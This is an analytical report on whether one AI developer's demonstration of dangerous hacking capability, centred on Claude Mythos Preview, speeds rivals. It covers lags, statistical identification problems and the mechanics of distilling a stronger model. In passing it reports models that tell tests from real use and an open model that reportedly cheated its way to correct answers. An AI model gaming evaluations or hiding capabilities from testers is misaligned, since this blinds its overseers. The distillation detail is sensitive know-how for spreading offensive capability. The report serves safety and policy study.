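# How dangerous AI capabilities spread to other developers after one developer demonstrates them

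## The question and the terms it needs

AI developers test their most advanced models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. When one developer finds such an ability, others who hear about it may develop it sooner than they would have without the news. This became a practical question on April 7, 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it publicly. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, often with no human help. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners and mentions more than 40 other organisations that would get access to repair their software first. It also warns that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

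Estimates of how long other developers would take to match Anthropic's Mythos model range from about six to eighteen months. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected comparable models from other companies in six to eighteen months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a range of six to twelve months for "many other AI companies". Gordon Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, mentions reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was about six months behind. For Chinese models, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, cites an estimate of seven months. A post on the forum LessWrong, *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible*, asked when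 models that anyone can download would catch up, and whether they were really six to nine months behind or their benchmark scores just made them look that close.

These are all estimates of a lag, the time between one developer crossing a threshold and another developer crossing the same one. A developer crosses a threshold when it or an outside evaluator finds that one of its models has a capability that somebody defined in advance as dangerous. The leader is the developer that crosses first, and a follower is any developer that has not crossed yet. The length of a lag does not show what caused it. OpenAI could cross six months after Anthropic because it learned something from Anthropic's announcement, or because it was already six months behind and kept working. The question here is whether the leader's announcement itself raises the chance that followers cross soon afterwards.

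### What the news reveals and what it changes

Observers can infer something about the leader's rivals from news of a crossing. If Anthropic got this far with chips and methods that its competitors also have, they are probably close, and some may already have a similar model in-house. There were signs of this in April. Axios added to its story that, according to one unnamed source, OpenAI was finalising a model similar to Mythos Preview. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "similar results" with his company's own coding model. Any model that OpenAI had nearly finished on April 7 was not a response to that day's news, which changed outsiders' beliefs about OpenAI but not how far along OpenAI was.

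The news can also change what rivals do next. A follower might move chips and people to work on the newly proven capability, search the leader's publications for hints, or try to train on the leader's outputs. This report covers only this second kind of effect.

In practice people easily confuse the two. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie doubted that Mythos Preview was unique, and noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. This could mean that older models already had more of the ability than anyone had noticed. But Aisle could run the comparison only because Anthropic had published the examples, and the next team can learn from a published example where to look. In *Claude Mythos #2*, the blogger thezvi raised roughly this objection, arguing that a fair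 test would ask the older models for new flaws of the same quality, or at least use prompts that do not point towards the answer. That seems right, and it means the Aisle result does not prove that nothing spread. If the examples made the search easier, then publishing them changed what others could do, even though nobody had trained a new model.

Developers may also reach the same threshold because of a common cause, a factor that moves several of them towards it without any influence between them. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic made its models better at coding in general, and their hacking ability was a side effect. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* describes Mythos as the first of a new crop of models trained on the next generation of chips. A rival that buys the same chips and pursues the same coding skills will move towards the same threshold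 even if it learns nothing from Anthropic. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later beat Mythos Preview on one test of attack-writing, but we cannot tell from the order of events whether Mythos helped to bring about GPT-5.6.

Nobody can run the comparison that would settle the question, which is between the follower's actual progress and the progress it would have made, with the same chips and staff, if the leader had crossed the threshold and kept quiet. The right comparison is with a silent leader, not one that never crossed the threshold, because some know-how (the knowledge needed to build a capability, as distinct from the chips, the data and the finished model) would get out even without an announcement. A silent leader's employees may still resign, and it may still sell access to its other models. Know-how that would have spread anyway should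 not be counted as an effect of the announcement.

Others can also find out before the announcement. According to thezvi, one observer had worked out by April 2 that Anthropic was auditing open-source software with an unannounced system, and Axios notes that it and other outlets had written about Mythos before the launch. The useful date is therefore that of the trigger event, which is a threshold crossing that has become known to other developers. It can fall days or weeks before the press release.

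How capabilities spread matters for any rule that halts training when one developer crosses a threshold. If know-how spreads beyond the leader before the halt or with the news of it, halting only the leader comes too late to contain the capability, and followers keep advancing. How much time the halt provides then depends on the catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's level after the leader stops.

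### How a model gets its capabilities

How developers make a model determines what can pass between them. These models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

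Post-training makes the base model useful. The developer may use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a chosen set of examples, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reinforcement learning works especially well for mathematics and code because a program can often check whether the answer is correct. Developers have also used it to train models to write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model produces while working towards an answer. Longer traces need more computing power when the model is used and tend to give better results on hard problems.

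Bengio and colleagues describe pre-training as needing a lot of data and chips, and post-training as needing a moderate number of chips but a great deal of skilled labour. They also find that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power used when the model is run. If that is right, the spread of know-how matters more than it did a few years ago, because a follower can learn a good recipe for reinforcement learning from a paper or a person but can't get a hundred thousand chips from an announcement.

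Computing power (usually called "compute") still limits what a follower can do with a recipe. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) treats compute as an AI developer's main input and points out that a developer must divide the same chips among serving customers, training stronger models and running safety research. A follower that already has many chips can therefore respond to a rival's news by reassigning some of them, without waiting for new data centres. A follower without enough chips may be unable to repeat the leader's work for a long time, even if it learns exactly what the leader did.

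A follower's quickest response is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and software to bring out what an existing model can already do, without further training. Drew Dennison, chief technology officer of the security firm Semgrep, told SC Media that the biggest differences in his company's tests came from the software around the model, not the choice of model. If that holds more widely, some followers may be closer to a threshold than their own test results suggest.

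The spread of a capability also depends on how developers release their models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights (the trained parameters) and lets customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and modify it, which makes its safeguards fairly easy to remove. So when a follower that publishes its weights crosses a threshold, the capability reaches everyone with suitable hardware, including people who could not have trained such a model themselves.

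### Capability thresholds

The idea of a threshold comes largely from the developers' own safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the three best-known: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each defines levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger security and tighter control over release if tests find that a model has reached one. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

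Regulators have often used training compute as a stand-in for capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> elementary calculations to train, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, but can learn about its capabilities only by testing it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

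The date of a crossing is therefore the date when the developer found it. A follower may have had a dangerous model for months without knowing it. When the leader announces its result, the follower has a reason to test harder and use better elicitation, and it may then report a crossing that it would otherwise have reported later or not at all. In that case, the announcement would have led to an earlier report without changing the model's capability. Any measured lag may partly reflect this effect.

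Mythos Preview fits the strict definition only loosely. Anthropic's announcement compared the model with human experts and did not cite a numbered policy level, although by June the company was describing the project as a lesson in what to do "when models cross important capability thresholds". Mythos Preview is still the most useful case, because rivals learned of the capability on a roughly known date and the capability led Anthropic to restrict access.

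Some policies provide for halting development as well as adding protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one that halts development only after a model has passed the developer's "Critical" level, and only if the developer has not specified safeguards for that level. Under that policy, a model with the dangerous capability can exist before work stops, and staff keep whatever they learned while building it.

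### Putting a number on "sooner"

"Sooner" needs a measure, and the convenient one is the hazard rate: the chance per month that a developer crosses a threshold, given that it has not yet done so. Gan uses the same measure for the risk of an AI catastrophe. If a follower's hazard rate is 2% a month and stays there, the chance that it crosses within six months is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^6 \approx 0.11,$$

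or about 11%. Suppose that a leader's announcement raises the rate to 3%. The six-month chance becomes about 17%, and the announcement has caused the difference of some five percentage points. These are invented figures, there to show the arithmetic.

An announcement can change an outside forecaster's beliefs about a follower without having any causal effect on the follower. A forecaster who had assumed a monthly rate of 2% might conclude from the announcement that the follower's rate had been 4% all along. By the same arithmetic, the six-month forecast would rise from 11% to about 22%.

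Real hazard rates will not stay constant. An effect that requires a new training run adds nothing to the rate in the first weeks but may add a good deal half a year later. The rate can also fall, because a leader that announces a dangerous model but withholds it gives followers a reason to hurry while denying them the outputs they could have trained on after an ordinary release.

### Four channels, and what to ask of each

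An announcement could raise a follower's hazard rate through four channels.

- In distillation, a follower trains its own model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher.
- Techniques can reach followers through papers and leaks, or through outsiders who reconstruct a method from hints.
- Staff who change employer bring along what they know, including tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that nobody has written down.
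- Learning that a capability is achievable can change what rivals choose to work on, which is the existence-proof effect.

The first step for each channel is to check whether it was already open before the announcement, as it often was. Goldstein cites the 512,000 lines of code that Anthropic accidentally published on March 31, 2026 as a reason to expect proliferation, but the leak came a week before the Mythos announcement, so the announcement cannot have caused it. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* observes that Chinese companies had already matched American models within months on several occasions, partly through distillation. Flows like these are part of the hazard rate that followers would have had without the announcement.

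Just Security argues that the restricted release of Mythos Preview raises the stakes for Chinese developers trying to keep pace, by distillation or any other means available. The announcement may well strengthen their motive, but a follower that was already distilling as fast as it could has little room to respond. The announcement could therefore add little to the spread of capabilities through distillation, even if that spread is large.

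How soon the addition could show depends on what the follower does. Better elicitation of an existing model could produce a result within days. Pre-training a new model in response to the news takes weeks or months for the training run alone, followed by post-training and testing, so a rival model that appears two weeks after the trigger event cannot have been produced this way.

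## How soon other developers have followed, and how much would have happened anyway

OpenAI matched one of Mythos Preview's best-known results within about a month. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, runs a test called The Last Ones, in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also succeeded in 3 of 10 runs.

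Whether the two models tied depended on the version of Mythos Preview. By May AISI had also tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. The research organisation Epoch AI traced much of the public disagreement about the two companies to this difference between versions. According to its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some testers had used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Some tests were also too easy to tell the models apart. Of the six longest tasks in AISI's set of self-contained hacking problems, GPT-5.5 solved five every time and Mythos Preview solved all six. Ten runs of The Last Ones are also too few to show which model is better. If both models had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by at least three runs about a quarter of the time.

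Developers' own declarations can fall almost as close together. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Eight weeks later, on July 17, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework. At the start of August, ten weeks after Anthropic's release, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for its own weapons threshold. All three companies acted out of caution, without proof that their models had the capability, and they word their thresholds differently. There is no equivalent series of declarations for hacking, because Anthropic did not tie Mythos Preview to a numbered level comparable to OpenAI's.

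### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models have taken months to match closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) paired recent open-weight models with earlier closed models that had similar scores and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. On simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.

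AISI's summary figure of 4 to 7 months slightly understates the lag of the other model it tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro. That model was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has few networks. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to elicit their capabilities.

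The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It narrowed too early for the Mythos announcement to have been the cause. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April, too soon after the announcement to be a response to it, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already used outside data to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind. AISI also warns that its July result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because it compared GLM-5.2 with models from before those jumps.

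The lag also depends on the ability: the developers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were both closer to the frontier in hacking than in general. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 hacked about as well as Opus 4.6 from February, but found its overall ability on par with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an overall lag of eight months, compared with the five months AISI found on short hacking tasks.

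The lag on a single test can depend on whether one counts the best run or the average. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed The Last Ones once in ten runs. Measured by first completion, Kimi K3 was 100 days behind Mythos Preview, counting from the Mythos announcement. But on average it reached step 17, one step further than Opus 4.6 had five months earlier, which makes the lag five months.

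Two estimates carry the series into the autumn. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared general scores. Side by side, the lags run from under a month to about eight:

| Follower | Basis of comparison | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, behind Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, by release date | Under a month | AISI |
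| OpenAI and Google, behind Anthropic | Precautionary declarations on biological weapons, 2025 | 8 and 10 weeks | The companies |
| Kimi K3, behind Mythos Preview | First completion of The Last Ones | 100 days | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
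| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months | CAISI, in Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General scores, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General scores, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

Most of these lags are measured between public releases rather than between the dates when each developer's model first had the capability. Anthropic, for example, had an early version of Mythos Preview in-house before April. If closed developers hold their models back for longer than open developers do, release dates understate how far behind followers are.

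### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

The best candidate is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety checks, and the public could download them four to five and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

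The main evidence comes from ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference of six could easily be due to chance. On an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had solved none of them.

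Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had predicted this outcome in April, so other sources' findings matter. Z.ai itself claimed less. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company reported that its model scored about the same as Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on the CyberGym benchmark (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower on ExploitBench (54.4% against 78.0%). The near-tie on CyberGym means little, because Epoch AI considers that benchmark nearly saturated. The ExploitBench gap is harder to dismiss, because Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

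Outside testers agree on a weaker claim, that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model so far. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months leaves open whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Counting back from August puts it level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview, while counting back from October or November reaches April. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, however, wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures".

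By December 2026 an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at turning known browser flaws into working attacks, in a test that Anthropic ran. The evidence puts GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview at hacking in general but does not show that it matched it. There is even less evidence for a claim that the Chinese security company 360 made in June, that its Tulongfeng system, which combines AI models with security data and automated tools, was equal to Mythos. The reporters Baptista and Chen note that nobody had independently verified this.

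### The spring forecasts against the outcome

Judged by the browser test, most forecasts were too slow. Logan Graham's forecast of six to eighteen months put the earliest date in October, but Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights by mid-September. The seven months that IAPS cited for Chinese models would have ended in November. Forecasts from AISI staff held up better because they were vaguer. In April they expected more models like Mythos Preview, and on June 4 Andrew Strait, a senior official there, said that open models could soon have similar hacking abilities, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). By a stricter measure, such as equal performance across many hacking tests, IAPS's seven months may turn out to be about right or even too short.

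In April, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", and the blogger thezvi predicted chaos. Lambert later revisited these forecasts of damage. A few weeks before his October post, he had argued that even an accidental open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, since little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published the weights. A wave of critical software flaws then followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his view afterwards but admitted he was nervous about it.

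### What OpenAI could have known

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as the Mythos announcement. Outsiders had seen signs of Mythos by April 2, and people at OpenAI may have heard something earlier in private. But even a full month's warning would have left little time to train and test a new model. OpenAI must have settled the model's size, data and most of its training before it could have learned anything useful about Mythos. This fits the April reports that the company was already finishing a similar model.

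The news could still have affected the last steps before release. OpenAI might have released the model sooner, tested its hacking ability more thoroughly or given it better tools. An earlier release would shorten the measured lag without making the model more capable.

GPT-5.5 therefore followed Mythos too soon to have been influenced much by it. Anthropic and OpenAI were already releasing similarly capable models at nearly the same time before Mythos was publicly known. In February, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which AISI names as the most capable hacking models of that month. GLM-5.2 later performed about as well as either.

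### Epoch AI's cyber index

To see how unusual Mythos Preview was, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model writes attacks on known flaws. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend in scores since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). That puts GPT-5.5 four or five months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview. The reports that OpenAI was about six months behind look reasonable on this index, although they looked badly wrong on the simulated network.

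The trend also gives a rough estimate of when rivals would have reached Mythos Preview's level without the news. A developer that stayed on the trend would have reached it around November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027. A closed developer that reached it in September 2026 would be earlier than the central estimate but well within the interval, so it could have done so anyway.

This is only a rough guess, because GPT-5.5 beat the trend without any plausible help from Anthropic's announcement. A follower being two or three months ahead of trend therefore isn't evidence that the announcement influenced it. Progress had also sped up before April. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. A trend that includes the slower period will make later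 models look early, regardless of what their developers knew.

AISI's figures also support the idea of a common cause. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that models can complete, and AISI calculated from METR's results that this length had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. That is close to the 4.7-month doubling time for hacking. If hacking ability is mostly a by-product of better coding, as Anthropic has said of its own models, the two should improve at similar rates, and this should happen at every company that trains its models to code.

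### How close independent developers would come anyway

Suppose that the best models' scores on some index rise by 15 points a year. Two developers follow this trend independently, and each one sits above or below it by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\approx 2.83$ points. The average size of such a difference, ignoring its sign, is about 0.80 times its standard deviation. Dividing by the yearly rise and converting to months gives the average time between their crossings of the same threshold:

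$$\frac{0.80 \times 2.83}{15}\times 12 \approx 1.8\ \text{months}.$$

Neither developer has learned anything from the other, but they will still cross within a month of each other about a third of the time. With five such developers instead of two, the first follower crosses on average only about 1.1 months after the leader, because any of the other four can be second.

Release schedules spread the dates further. If each developer releases a new top model every four months, on its own calendar, two developers that reach a level on the same day will release models at that level 1.3 months apart on average. A developer with fewer chips may also be permanently below the trend, and one that is 7.5 points below will lag by six months even if nobody has slowed it down.

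All these inputs are invented. Still, OpenAI's biology declaration came eight weeks, or almost exactly 1.8 months, after Anthropic's, and a lag of that length needs no special explanation.

### Multiple discovery

Sociologists noticed the same pattern in science a century ago and called it multiple discovery. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once the ideas and tools needed to solve a problem exist, and enough able people are working on it, someone will solve it, and often several people will.

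Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that even discoveries made by one person would often have been made by others too, had those rivals not given up when they learned that somebody had already succeeded. Critics have objected that lists of multiple discoveries treat loosely similar achievements as the same one, and that some coincidences will occur by chance when many people attempt many problems.

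Merton's argument needs adjusting for AI. Once one scientist publishes a discovery, rivals have little reason to finish the same work, so they become less likely to make the discovery themselves. An AI developer that comes second still wants a model to sell, and customers will still buy it. Followers therefore have one less reason to stop, so AI developers should reach the same capability at nearly the same time more often than Merton's cases would suggest, even if none of them copies another.

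### Why the record of crossings does not settle it

A cluster of crossings can arise because each one raises the chance of the next, which statisticians call contagion, or because all the developers share conditions that make crossings likely. The two can look identical. Imagine that every developer's hazard rate is 9% a month when chips are plentiful and methods are ripe, and 1% a month when they are not. An outsider who considers both situations equally likely will give a follower a 5% chance of crossing next month. Then the leader crosses. This was nine times as likely in good conditions as in bad ones, so the outsider now puts 90% on good conditions, and the forecast for the follower becomes

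$$0.9\times 9\% + 0.1 \times 1\% = 8.2\%.$$

The follower's real chance has not changed. But if every follower had started at 5% and the leader's news had really raised that to 8.2%, the outsider would have made the same forecasts before and after the news. The mathematician William Feller pointed out in 1943 that the same distribution of events can come from true contagion or from independent events whose underlying rates differ. More crossings with exact dates would help distinguish the two, because contagion should raise the rate only after the news. With a handful of developers and one or two thresholds, there are too few crossings to fit a model that tests for this.

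The economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty, which he called the reflection problem, in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Members of a group often behave alike. This may be because each responds to what the others do or to what they are like, or because they all face the same circumstances. Manski showed that, in a standard linear model, data on how individuals and their group behave cannot separate these explanations. He compared the problem to watching a person and their mirror image move together and trying to tell which one causes the other's movements without knowing how mirrors work.

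A version with two developers shows why this matters for a halt. Let $A$ and $B$ be their yearly progress in points, let $c$ be the part that comes from shared causes, and let $\beta$ be how much each gains from a point of progress by the other:

$$A = c + \beta B, \qquad B = c + \beta A, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = B = \frac{c}{1-\beta}.$$

Suppose both developers advance by 15 points a year. This could mean that $c = 15$ and $\beta = 0$, so neither affects the other. It could equally mean that $c = 7.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so half of each developer's progress depends on the other's. The scores would be the same every year in both cases. But if a regulator halts $A$, $B$ continues at 15 points a year in the first case and slows to 7.5 in the second, which would double the time $B$ needs to catch up.

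### Evidence that could separate them

A demonstration cannot have influenced another developer's model if that model came out sooner than the developer could have responded. Responding can take much less time than a full training run. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it further in longer and more varied task environments. The two releases were about two months apart, so a developer with a good base model could perhaps respond to a demonstration with a stronger model in that time. Other teams' quick reconstruction of OpenAI's first reasoning model also suggests that a fast response is possible. Even so, GPT-5.5 came too soon to have been a response. Kimi K3, at 100 days, and GLM-5.3, at more than four months, came late enough for their developers to have reacted, though this does not show that they did. Z.ai said the hacking skill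 emerged during post-training, much as Anthropic had said of its own model's skill.

A follower that suddenly departs from its earlier trend would be stronger evidence. AISI measured leading open-weight models as 4 to 7 months behind. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of trend, so an open-weight developer on its earlier trend would have matched it 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's browser test at least six months before that.

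Taken alone, that looks like a break from the earlier trend, but there may be no break on the broader index. If Barry counts his 6 to 7 months from August, GLM-5.3 was about where the earlier trend would have put it. If there was a real break, Z.ai's new training environments could explain it even without any news from Anthropic. A follower could also appear to break from the trend just by retesting an existing model more thoroughly after April.

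The most promising evidence is a difference between followers with and without access to the leader's model. In one example, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks, but in the joint British and American test it took full control of the browser component on none of the 41 flaws, against an average of 20 for the leading US models. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on outputs from Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, so the training data would have lacked examples of that ability.

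This would explain the gap, but so would a decision by Moonshot to spend less effort on hacking. GLM-5.2 also doesn't fit the pattern, because it was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. And early access did not obviously help Amazon. Its cloud division was using Mythos Preview to check its own software by June, yet in December the company's open-weight model Ergo was almost twice as far behind on general scores as Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is a weak test, though, because being allowed to scan software with a model doesn't mean being allowed to train on its outputs. A better test would be a developer that gained or lost access to the leader's outputs on a known date while its chips and staff stayed the same.

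## How training on a stronger model's outputs transfers a capability

A model can learn new abilities by training on a stronger model's outputs. The clearest public evidence comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released R1, a model that writes long reasoning traces, and six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. DeepSeek used its own model's outputs, but an outsider with enough of them could have followed the same steps, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail.

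### From prompts to a trained student

A distiller starts by choosing prompts. DeepSeek mostly chose problems in mathematics and programming, where it could check the answers automatically. It then had an intermediate version of R1 write several responses to each prompt, each with a reasoning trace and a final answer.

DeepSeek then filtered the responses, keeping only those with correct answers and removing traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other everyday tasks, for a total of 804,745. The average example was 5,355 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the full set contained about 4.3 billion tokens. Roughly three quarters of the examples were mathematics or code.

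DeepSeek used open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families as the students and trained them with supervised fine-tuning. It went through the examples two or three times, adjusting each student's weights to make it more likely to produce the teacher's outputs.

A company that wanted the best possible model would follow this with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. DeepSeek skipped that step to show what distillation could do alone, but noted that adding it could make the students substantially better. A developer that included it would therefore probably get higher scores from the same data.

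### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then picking one. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's probabilities are from a target. In classical distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the target is the teacher's full set of probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the loss for one token in a form equivalent to

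$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = -\tau^2\sum_{a=1}^{V} p_T(a)\,\log q_S(a),$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $p_T(a)$ and $q_S(a)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $a$. The temperature $\tau$ can flatten both sets of probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for more. Busbridge and colleagues got the best students with $\tau = 1$, which leaves the probabilities as they are.

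A distiller who has only the teacher's text can use a simpler loss, where $x$ is the token that the teacher actually wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log q_S(x).$$

Suppose a teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 90% of the time, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student's probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. The classical loss is about 0.60. The text loss is 0.51 if the teacher wrote Canberra, 1.20 if it wrote Sydney and 2.30 if it wrote Melbourne, which also averages about 0.60 over many samples. Sampled text therefore trains the student towards the same target as the teacher's probabilities, but with more noise, so the student needs more examples. The distiller can improve the target by dropping every response that says Sydney or Melbourne, so that the student learns only from the teacher's correct answers.

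Outsiders usually have only the text that a closed model produces. Its API returns at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand. Developers may also hide the reasoning trace, so a student model trained only on final answers has to learn the missing steps without examples. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its Claude models now summarise their reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training. Anyone can run an open-weight teacher and record everything it computes, including the full token probabilities and reasoning trace.

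A developer that can't see the stronger model's token probabilities may not be at much of a disadvantage. DeepSeek had full access to R1 and still trained its student models on sampled text. Its paper describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning, although a footnote in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that the students learned from token probabilities. If DeepSeek's account is right, the R1 students are a fair guide to what an outsider could achieve with reasoning traces alone.

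The probabilities matter more for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempt and the teacher's probabilities show, token by token, what it should have written instead. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examined four competition mathematics problems and found that the teacher's guidance helped most on attempts that the student got wrong. The students had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so this may not hold for larger ones. An outsider can't use a closed model as the teacher in this way, but can approximate the method by asking the model to grade or correct the student's attempts in words.

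### Why copying a solution is cheaper than finding it

In reinforcement learning, a model has to find good solutions by trial and error. DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each problem 16 times and compares the reward $r_i$ for each attempt with the rewards for the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

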